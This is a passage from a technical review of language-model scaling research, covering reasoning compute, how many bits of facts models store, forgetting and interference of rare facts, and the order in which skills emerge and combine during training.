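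Longer reasoning also changes the best size for a model. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so generation uses more total compute than training once a model has generated more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Chinchilla would reach that point after generating 4.2 trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 4,200 tokens each. In a hypothetical example with a billion tasks, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues found that the best number of training tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget and exceeds 20 at large budgets.

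If reasoning can partly replace size, training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) discusses a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recommend using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and reasoning compute, though they call this measure imperfect.

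### Skills that remain out of reach

If a model has not learned a skill at all, r is zero and so is 1 − (1 − r)^t, however many steps the model takes. The model can sometimes use simpler skills instead, as in the multiplication example, but these are less likely to help with a missing fact. A model that has never learned the offside rule can't work it out from arithmetic, although it could look it up with a search tool.

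The paper's main formula violates this limit. It uses the probability that the model has acquired a skill as the probability of applying it successfully at each step, so it treats a missing skill as one that sometimes works. Suppose a model has acquired half the skills on a level and a task needs five of them. The probability that it has all five is only 3%, and if it lacks any of them, no amount of reasoning on that level can complete the task. Yet if the model always chooses the right skill, the formula gives a 62% probability of success with ten steps and over 99% with twenty. Another factor in the formula should prevent this, namely the share of skills in the giant component raised to the power m, but it doesn't because the faulty calculation of links makes that share almost 100%.

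The paper also gives some evidence on how common such impossible tasks are. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues fitted a curve to published results for five models that had tried the same competition mathematics problems many times. The curve allows for problems that a model has no chance of solving. Only the fit for Pythia-2.8B, the weakest of the five by estimated loss, needed to include such problems, and the researchers attributed this to the model's short output limit. The other four appeared to have at least a small chance on every problem. But this kind of fit can hardly distinguish a very small chance from none, and a model can also reach a correct final answer by luck.

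The limit of longer reasoning is clearer for agents. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how success on each task grows with the number of tokens an agent uses, and also uses a random-walk model. On a given task, the number of tokens needed for success varied little on a logarithmic scale, so success rose along a fairly steep S-curve. The skill walk predicts this for long tasks. If a task needs 100 skills and each step succeeds 5% of the time, the task takes 2,000 steps on average, with a typical deviation of only about 10%. However, new models also succeeded on tasks that earlier models in the series had not solved, and the older models' results gave little indication of which tasks these would be. The new models may have acquired missing skills, but a large increase in a very small r would look the same.

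### The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compared their theory with published results for two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each model's accuracy had risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens or computation it used, and the theory produced similar lines.

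The match is weak evidence. The simulation for Claude depends on more than a dozen numbers the team chose by hand, including the range of difficulty (levels 60 to 70), the number of skills per task (2 to 15) and the tokens per step. The training budgets are outside estimates. The simulation also assumes that both models are ordinary dense networks trained at 20 tokens per parameter, which the paper concedes may be wrong.

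The straight line is probably due in large part to two of these choices. Near level 65, replacing skills with ones from the next level down takes about twice as many steps, so doubling the budget lets a model tackle tasks about one level harder. If the tasks are spread evenly over eleven levels, each doubling adds about an eleventh of them, and accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. A different spread of difficulty would give a different curve.

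For o1, they kept the structural constants and changed only the budgets for training and reasoning. The similarity between the two cases limits the strength of this evidence, since the test is the same and the estimated training budgets differ by only 13%. The team presents the comparison as an illustration with rounded values. A stronger test would fix the constants on one exam and predict the results on another whose difficulty had been measured independently.

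### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Reasoning models learn to use their extra steps largely through reinforcement learning. In terms of the walk, this training could make a model choose the right skill more often, apply its skills more reliably, or acquire new ones. Any of these could raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show which occurred.

Suppose a model has all five skills that a task needs and applies them perfectly, but at each of the task's five steps it chooses the right skill only 20% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.03% of attempts. Training that raises the 20% to 80% would increase its success rate to 33%. This would look like a new ability, even though the original model had a 96% chance of solving the task at least once in 10,000 attempts. To show that training has added a skill, researchers need tasks that the original model fails even with a very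 large number of attempts, or artificial tasks whose basic skills they control.

Countdown, the game in which a player combines numbers to reach a target, comes close to the second kind because it needs only basic arithmetic. Park and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and reuse parts of calculations in structures they had not practised. They remained weak at calculations with most of the operations on the right, such as 9 − (6 × (3 − 1)), even compared with others that had the same number of nested steps.

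*Composition-RL* found that practice on problems with two linked parts also improved its medium-sized models' accuracy on three-part problems, from 46% to 74% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 70% to 80% for one with 14 billion. The paper suggests that linked problems may teach new recombination skills. It also offers the simpler explanation that such problems indirectly reward correct intermediate results. Some of the gain would then come from better reliability on each part.

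Whether this counts as adding a skill depends partly on whether combining skills is itself a skill. If it is, as in Zhao and colleagues' "meta-skill", reinforcement learning can strengthen it and perhaps create it. There is less evidence that reinforcement learning creates new basic skills. In the string-operation experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing.

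Training on a specific problem can still succeed where search has stalled. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that extending its search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips raised the share of problems solved on two tests by over 10 percentage points. Training the system further on problems that remained unsolved raised the share by another 15 points. Unlike search, this training changes the network's parameters, so it could add skills as well as improve the choice between existing ones. But the training also used much more computation, with many of the new solutions appearing within the first 50 TPU-days, so the result doesn't show that a search using the same amount of computation would have failed.

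## Tests on trained models: what larger models learn that smaller ones do not

In Nayak and Varshney's theory, a small model that has trained on plenty of text but doesn't know a rare fact never had room to store it. But the model may instead have learned the fact and then forgotten it while training on other text. That would conflict with the theory, because in peeling a learned concept stays learned and helps the model learn from other texts. Since 2024, researchers have measured both how much models can store and how much they forget.

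### How many facts fit into a model

Invented facts are useful for measuring how much a model stores, because it can't already know or guess them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. The information in a random choice is easy to count, so a choice among 200 cities contains log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. One person's details add up to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

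GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of about four million people. With 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

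Later measurements gave similar numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also found that models memorise details until they reach this capacity, then start to generalise, after which they hold less information about the specific training data.

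Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest single-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training carefully and trained the models on each fact up to 40,000 times. The width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because every person or place had its own row in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and for the largest set that table held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, the models for the six largest sets stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

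Facts with a pattern, such as "if a is b's sibling, then b is a's sibling", fit into smaller models than random facts did. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, this advantage disappeared, and all the models had to be larger.

The finding that models store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter supports the concept theory's assumption that a model's room for concepts grows in proportion to its size, but it fits the theory's published constants less well. At 2 bits per parameter, the 200,000 parameters that Nayak and Varshney allow for one concept could store the details of more than 8,000 fictional people. The 2,500 parameters in the 2025 version could store about 100. Either a concept takes much more information to store than a fact, or most of those parameters do something else.

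The number of times a model sees each fact is a more serious difficulty, because in the theory a model's capacity depends only on its number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in the database Wikidata in 100 passes. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in Lu and colleagues' experiments kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. The estimate therefore reflects how long the models trained as well as how much they could hold.

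### Facts that have to compete with web text

In these experiments, the models trained only on facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on one part useful text mixed with seven parts junk. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per useful fact, 3 with 300 exposures, and 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the factor of 20 to 2, with the same model size and number of exposures.

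Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training Pythia models on a mixture of synthetic biographies and educational web pages. A fact counted as learned if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens of training, small models got almost nothing right. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when biographies made up less of the mixture.

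The share of biographies had a similar threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them at shares of 10% to 25% and began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause them. Practice examples for calculating the slope of a line showed the same pattern.

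Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The model had enough capacity to store the facts. If these biographies contain about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 320,000 would take up roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters can store at 2 bits each.

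Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model fills limited space with whatever reduces its loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size N as A/N^α. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the loss by about αA/N^(α+1). A unit spent on a fact reduces it in proportion to how often the fact comes up. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold,

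threshold frequency ∝ 1/N^(α+1).

Since all the biographies were equally common, they all became worth storing at the same point, which produced the jump.

The quantization model implies the same law for the rarest quantum that a network of size N has room for. Gu and colleagues tested the exponent with 10,000 biographies of unequal frequency. They predicted 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger learns facts 14 times rarer. They also tested Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency. The popularity of the least popular facts that a model reliably knew also fell roughly as a power of its size.

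### Comparing countries

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied the skill of deciding which of two countries is larger, which requires facts as well as a calculation. They counted the skill as learned when the countries' true areas helped predict the model's choices, even after accounting for how often the training text mentioned each country and which one came first in the question.

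Models with 163 million parameters, trained on 1.1 billion tokens, didn't learn the comparison from natural text alone, or when worked examples made up 0.01% of the text. They mostly chose by position. At 0.1% they learned it after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. Since the total amount of text was fixed, a smaller share also meant fewer examples. Unlike Gu and colleagues' longer runs, this experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of examples.

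Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and saved versions from throughout training. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas during the main stage of training. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

These results conflict with the concept theory's claim that having too many parameters for the available text can prevent learning. After 400 billion tokens, the largest model had trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter. With Nayak and Varshney's constants, that is 3.1 texts per concept, well below the peeling threshold of 4.53, so under the theory the model should have learned about 7% of its 160,000 learnable concepts. The 13-billion-parameter model should have learned nearly all of its 65,000 by then. Yet the larger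 model could compare countries and the smaller one could not. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although the evidence covers only one skill, with one training run per size.

### Rare tasks in small and large models

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (May 2026) try to explain such differences, starting from the scaling laws. If a model's size leaves a loss that no amount of data can remove, a sufficiently small model can never match a large one's loss. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss even with unlimited text. (The paper quotes 0.46 as Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.34, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact value.) But the formula doesn't show whether the small model lacks particular abilities or is slightly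 worse at everything.

Huang and colleagues built a simple network that compresses 1,024 inputs into a limited number of internal features and uses them for 32 tasks. Some tasks are common and others rare, and each needs several features, the first of which matters most. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

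Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, so the common task's first three features have utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's first feature has 0.15. A network with room for two features uses both for the common task, while a network with room for three also represents the rare task's first feature. The smaller network could have represented the rare task, but doing so would have increased its total loss.

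In training, the networks followed this ranking closely. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, and the networks did no better on the tasks they had not learned by the end of the shorter run.

They then tested what networks retain between encounters with a rare task. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps, then presented all the missed examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they learned and added to it with each batch.

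A task produces strong gradients only while there is something left to learn about it. Once a wide network has fully learned the common tasks, they hardly change its parameters. A narrow network never finishes learning them, so their gradients keep overwriting whatever else it has learned. In the paper's simplest case, with a single neuron, each step on the common task shrinks the neuron's alignment with the rare one by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, 88% of the alignment remains after 64 steps but only 8% after 1,280.

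In this network, the rare feature survives only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature the network holds. Otherwise, the common tasks eventually displace it. So small models do learn something about rare tasks, but they then lose it because they lack the room to keep it.

### The same test in language models

Huang and colleagues repeated the study with five OLMo language models, which they call 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B after their approximate parameter counts (the smallest actually has 7 million). They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks inserted. In both tasks, 100 unrelated words stand for the numbers 0 to 99. In one, the model says whether the first of two words stands for the smaller number. In the other, it adds the two numbers and gives the last two digits of the sum as a word. Half of the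 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training and the other half served as a test, so a model could pass only by working out what the words stood for.

The larger models learned rarer tasks. When the comparison task appeared once every 40,000 to 400,000 tokens, model size affected only the speed of learning. Models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task. When the task appeared once every 4 million tokens, or once per training batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another and stopped improving. At that rate, each training pair would have appeared only about ten times in a full run of 50,000 batches. Larger models also did better on this rare task for the same amount of computation.

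The spacing of examples mattered here too. Giving a model 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than giving it one example in every batch, even though the total was the same. When the examples came in bursts, the larger models kept more of the improvement than the smaller ones.

The team also compared gradients in the neurons that mattered most for the task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 1B model, the similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient for the task was almost exactly 0. In the 20M model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. This shows that ordinary text disturbs the relevant neurons more in a small model. But because the average was positive, these updates would have helped with the task about as often as they hurt it, or more often, so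 the effect of spacing is better evidence of overwriting.

Huang and colleagues don't claim that interference fully explains scaling. They didn't test larger models or models trained for very long on ordinary text, and their artificial tasks cover a limited range of frequencies.

### Forgetting with room to spare

Reminding a model of old material does not always prevent forgetting, which suggests that overwriting is not the whole problem. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained one 6-million-parameter transformer on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then taught both more Spanish. During this second stage, they reminded each model of old material by penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. The model first trained on fewer tokens improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the other could improve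 in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

A model's capacity is therefore limited even without interference. The experiment also shows that a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio still has a lot of spare capacity, whereas the concept theory says that a model at its best ratio has already learned nearly everything it has room for. Marek and colleagues found that models of the same size had less and less spare capacity as they trained on more text.

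Other studies suggest that models normally forget some facts during training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) had already described a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between encounters with a fact that still allows a model to learn it. If the gap is longer, the model forgets the fact before the next encounter. Huang and colleagues' results explain why larger models can learn facts despite longer gaps. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 steps and found that it kept both learning and forgetting facts as training continued.

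Repeating documents during training can reduce a model's recall of the facts in them. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with a billion parameters went through the same documents 100 times. Its recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the text kept falling. None of the models tested ever learned certain rare people, places or organisations.

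### One rare fact, three predictions

Suppose a few training texts mention an obscure chemist's birthplace, each in a sentence that contains nothing else new to the network, and a small network can't state the birthplace after training. In the quantization model, the network learns more useful quanta first, so it learns the birthplace late, or never if those quanta fill its parameters. In the concept model, the network needs only one such sentence, if the birthplace is among the concepts it has room for. If interference is the cause, the network learns a little from each sentence but loses it before the next. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the experimental results.

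| Change | Quantization model | Concept model | Interference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same mixture | helps, unless the model is full | helps, if the fact is learnable | hardly helps | almost no gain below the threshold (Gu and colleagues) |
| Larger share of the mixture | fact moves up the ranking | no effect on what is learnable | shorter gaps, less loss | sudden gain (Gu and colleagues) |
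| Same number of encounters, in rarer bursts | no effect | no effect | more loss | worse learning (Huang and colleagues) |
| More parameters, same text | room for rarer quanta | more room, but can prevent learning | less loss | rarer tasks learned (Huang and colleagues) |

The quantization model best explains what a model ends up knowing. It predicts that limited capacity goes to whatever is most useful, and its predicted threshold frequency is close to the measured one. Its rule for data is less accurate, because it implies that 3,000 encounters should have been more than enough for a model with spare capacity. Interference explains how training enforces the ranking by usefulness and why spacing matters. The concept model does worst. Letting more useful concepts take up capacity first could fix it, but this would break the assumption that all concepts are equally common, which its peeling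 threshold depends on.

None of this shows that models know each fact either fully or not at all. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the titles, authors and dates. The quality of the answers rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. But the scores average over many references and give partial credit, so the curve could be smooth even if models learn many individual facts suddenly.

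### What can make a fact learnable

If usefulness decides what a model keeps, a fact can become learnable without changing the model's size. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model that was learning almost none of its 1.28 million biographies. When they removed 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to 40%. When they removed only 37.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. They also took real biographies from Wikipedia and added short versions with only the name, birth date and occupation. This roughly tripled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

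A model's design also affects how well it learns rare facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different types and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed considerably on rare ones. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model with a large bank of extra parameters. The model uses only the few parameters relevant to the current text, so training on that text leaves the rest of the bank unchanged. This protects rare facts from being overwritten.

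Whether a fact is "unlearnable" therefore depends on the model, the mixture of text and the training method. A model can store only a limited amount, roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter in these experiments, but its size alone doesn't determine which facts it fails to learn.

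## Tests on trained models: the order in which skills appear and whether they combine

The experiments on storage and forgetting mostly tested separate facts, but the concept theories also make three predictions about skills that build on one another. A model should learn simple skills before the skills that depend on them. It should be able to combine the parts it knows once the training text contains enough links between them. Because those links form within a narrow range, new skills should also appear suddenly. Researchers have tested all three predictions on trained transformers. The best-controlled tests use artificial languages, and only some of their results hold for models trained on web text.

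### Which skills help in learning others

Chen, Roberts and colleagues made an early attempt to find an order among skills in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, which appeared in July 2023, the same month as Arora and Goyal's theory. In their definition, skill A has a link to skill B if a model trained on equal parts of A and B needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. Only half of the mixture is B, so training on A has to make up for the missing B data.

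In one test, a model with 125 million parameters read scrambled chains of statements, such as "b is not y, r is 1, y is not r", and had to give the value of one letter. Here b is the third letter in the chain, because its value depends on y, which depends on r. To reach the same loss on third-letter questions, training on equal parts of questions about the first, second and third letters took 35.9% fewer steps than training on third-letter questions alone. The model needed only about a fifth as many third-letter examples. The effect was smaller on more ordinary tasks. When a model was learning to write questions in Spanish, replacing three quarters of the examples with English question writing and with question answering in both languages lowered its loss by 4.1%.

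One skill can help a model learn another without being a prerequisite for it. Practice on the tens digit of a sum reduced the number of steps needed to learn the ones digit by 32%, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens digits. The links between skills also depend on how researchers divide the data. A random division links every group to every other, and a very fine one can leave the groups unrelated. A general collection of instructions, divided by instruction type, had 97.4% of all possible links, while a collection of legal texts, divided by source, had 3.9%.

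### The order of 91 tasks

Chen and colleagues controlled what their models trained on. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether models learn skills in a common order when nobody arranges the training data. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and reversing the result to get "olleh".

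The ten models came from four families: OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion), LLM360 (two 7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on a lot of code) and Pythia (four sizes from 410 million to 12 billion). Liu and colleagues tested about 20 versions of each, all saved within the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first version that gave exactly the right answer more than 80% of the time.

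Copying and simple pronouns came first in all the models, followed by changes between capital and small letters, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder and combined tasks came last. To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used the rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated the comparison for nine of the models with other definitions of "learned":

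| When a task counts as learned | Pairs of models | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| above 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| above 80% in three versions in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| at 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| at 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

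Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in the last two rows to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. But the treatment of tasks that a model never learned may matter as much. These tasks all share last place, so if two models fail at the same tasks, their rankings of those tasks match automatically. If two models both failed at the same 30 of 90 tasks and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69. Scores on combinations that involve reversing a word usually stayed at zero, so some tasks were too hard for nearly every model. When thresholds are relative to a model's best score, most of these tasks no longer share last place. The figure of 0.81 therefore partly measures agreement about which tasks are too difficult.

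The test of prerequisites is more direct. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it came before only one part, and in 3 before both. If the three tasks came in random order, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times, so the order is clearly not random. But scoring alone would produce some of this pattern, because a model has to get each step right about 89% of the time to reach 80% on a two-step task. The combined task would therefore come later even if combining the steps required no learning.

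All three cases in which the combination appeared before both of its parts involved giving a first letter. The simple version of this task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined versions use single words. The simple version may therefore have been harder than the step needed in the combination.

Models can also learn skills in the same order without one skill being a prerequisite for another. Copying is probably useful far more often than Spanish vocabulary in any large collection of text, so the quantization model would also predict that copying is learned first. The saved versions were tens of billions of tokens apart, too far to show the order of the earliest skills. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to above 90% on matching verbs to their subjects between 128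 million and 4 billion tokens. Within that period, it seemed to learn irregular plurals before sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, using only the model's progress on other tasks with similar internal representations. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state just before it answered, and they gave more weight to tasks whose averages were close to the combined task's. Across models, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in the true curves. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the typical error grew in every model, by 13.5 percentage points on average. Combined tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, which fits the "meta-skill" of combining that Zhao and colleagues proposed after their Skill-Mix experiments.

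### Pairs that never appeared together

To test whether a model can combine two parts connected only by a path of links, researchers have to know all the links, which is impossible for web text. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, therefore invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. An entity such as "man" can have any property in its class, such as "tall", but the training sentences pair it with only about 15% of those properties. A grammar sets the word order. The team trained transformers on a stream of new sentences to write their own sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words.

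The models learned in stages. They began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which verbs can join which subjects and objects, and their scores on the other two tasks jumped soon afterwards. Their accuracy at choosing descriptive properties stayed just above 10%, about what random choice among ten classes would give, until roughly 10,000 steps. It then began to improve and eventually reached 30% to 35%. The team estimated that remembering pairs from the training sentences could explain an accuracy of at most 20%, so the models must have inferred pairs they had never encountered.

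The predicted threshold comes from the same counting of neighbours as in earlier sections. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the probability that a given entity and property have appeared together. From one entity, links lead to p × K properties on average, and each of those leads to p × E further entities. A giant component therefore appears when p² × E × K exceeds 1, or

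p > 1/√(E × K).

The number of linked pairs at this point is √(E × K). For one class of the invented language, that is about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25%.

If training adds new pairs at a steady rate, the number of steps before the models start to infer unseen pairs should be proportional to √K, so four times as many properties should double it. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this pattern. When they divided the number of steps by √K, the starting points of the curves' rises lined up. The number of descriptive properties did not affect how long the models took to learn to match verbs with subjects and objects, as expected for a separate part of the language.

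The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences that contain descriptive properties, where the delay grew as K^1.5. At that rate, quadrupling the number of properties would make the delay eight times as long. Doubling the number of entities raised the exponent to nearly 2. The team cannot explain this but suspects that other things the model must learn for this task interfere.

The theory also implies that some pairs stay out of reach. Suppose the training text mentions walking men, stoic men, walking lawyers and ringing telephones. A model could infer that lawyers can be stoic, because a path leads from "lawyer" to "walk", from there to "man", and then to "stoic". No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring". Lubana and colleagues express this with a table D that has a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever a pair has appeared. After n steps of inference, the table becomes

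(D × Dᵀ)ⁿ × D,

where Dᵀ is D with rows and columns exchanged. Each entry counts the paths of a certain length between an entity and a property. The entry for stoic lawyers rises from 0 to 1 after one step, while the entry for ringing lawyers remains 0 however many steps follow.

In this example the model is right not to make the inference, because lawyers and telephones belong to different classes. But if the training text left two halves of the same class unconnected, the model also could not infer valid pairs that span the two halves. Repeating the existing sentences would not help, because the model would need a new sentence that links the halves.

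The experiment is good evidence that the amount of linked data affects when a transformer starts to combine known parts. It doesn't show that a path between an entity and a property is enough for the model to combine them. The training sentences can contain 15% of the pairs in each class, about 60 times the threshold, so practically every entity and property in a class is connected. The concept theory implies that a model should then handle nearly all pairs, but these models got only about a third of their choices right and were improving slowly. Just above the threshold, the theory's giant component grows in proportion to the excess density rather than jumping in size, which matches the bend in the measured curves.

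Web text is also harder to handle because its classes overlap. The sentence "Lawyers ring their clients" would join the two groups in the example, creating a path from telephones to stoicism. In a large collection of text, such chance links must connect almost everything, so a model that treated every path as valid would allow nonsensical combinations. It has to take into account how densely parts are linked. Lubana and colleagues note that the threshold for separating densely linked groups in a random graph scales in the same way, so their prediction could still hold. They leave tests on language models such as Pythia to future work.

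### Features that form before the loss falls

An ability that appears suddenly in a model's answers may have formed slowly inside it. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems with known solution methods, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network of points. On six of them, as compute increased, the lowest loss the models could reach changed little over a wide range, then fell steeply. The researchers measured loss, so the scoring of answers can't have caused the drop.

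The team then looked for intermediate results inside the models. In an addition problem, for example, each step can pass a carry to the next position. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the carry from the model's internal state, and compared it with a probe on an untrained network. For the early positions in the sum, the probes could read the carry before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call intermediate results that appear before the loss drops "quiet features". They also found quiet features in multiplication, in one of the search problems, and in the task of identifying the part of a list with the largest sum.

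A correct carry may not help a model at first, because each binary digit of a sum is the parity of three bits (the two digits in that position and the carry). As in Michaud and colleagues' parity problem, a model that knows only two of the three bits can only guess the digit.

To test whether the features matter, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the internal state of trained models. Removing the carry raised the loss on adding 16-bit numbers from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing another feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference with 16-bit numbers but raised the loss to 0.79 with 32-bit numbers. These models had already mastered addition, so the test shows that they ended up using the carry, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later drop in loss. After the drop, many quiet features again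 became harder to read, perhaps because the models switched to a different representation.

This fits poorly with the quantization model, in which each new quantum reduces the loss as soon as the network learns it. It fits the upper half of Nayak and Varshney's theory better, because there a model can learn prerequisites without visible gain until it has learned the last one. But the features didn't always appear in the order the standard solution method needs them, and some that depend on each other appeared together.

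A similar gap exists in models trained on web text. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the final step of the Pythia models, which converts the internal state into a score for each possible next token. They call this step the readout, and a model has to learn it. After 1,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers applied the fully trained model's readout to the same internal state, the continuation was "are". They also used probes to confirm that the early model's internal states already encoded whether the subject was singular or plural.

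The readout reorganised mainly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. To test its role, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between internal state and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The timing of an early ability's appearance can therefore depend on the readout, the last step of the network, as well as on when the model learned the underlying information. This hardly affects the order that Liu and colleagues measured, because most of their saved versions come from much later in training.

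Both studies show that a model's answers can lag behind what it represents, but the explanation from artificial tasks doesn't apply as readily to web text. The Pythia models' answers lagged because the models lacked a part of the network that serves every task, not another prerequisite of the same skill.

### Following features through training

A probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features without choosing them in advance. These small networks learn a long list of features, called a dictionary, and describe each internal state of a language model as a sum of a few of them. A variant called a crosscoder uses one dictionary for several saved versions of a model, so researchers can follow a feature through training.

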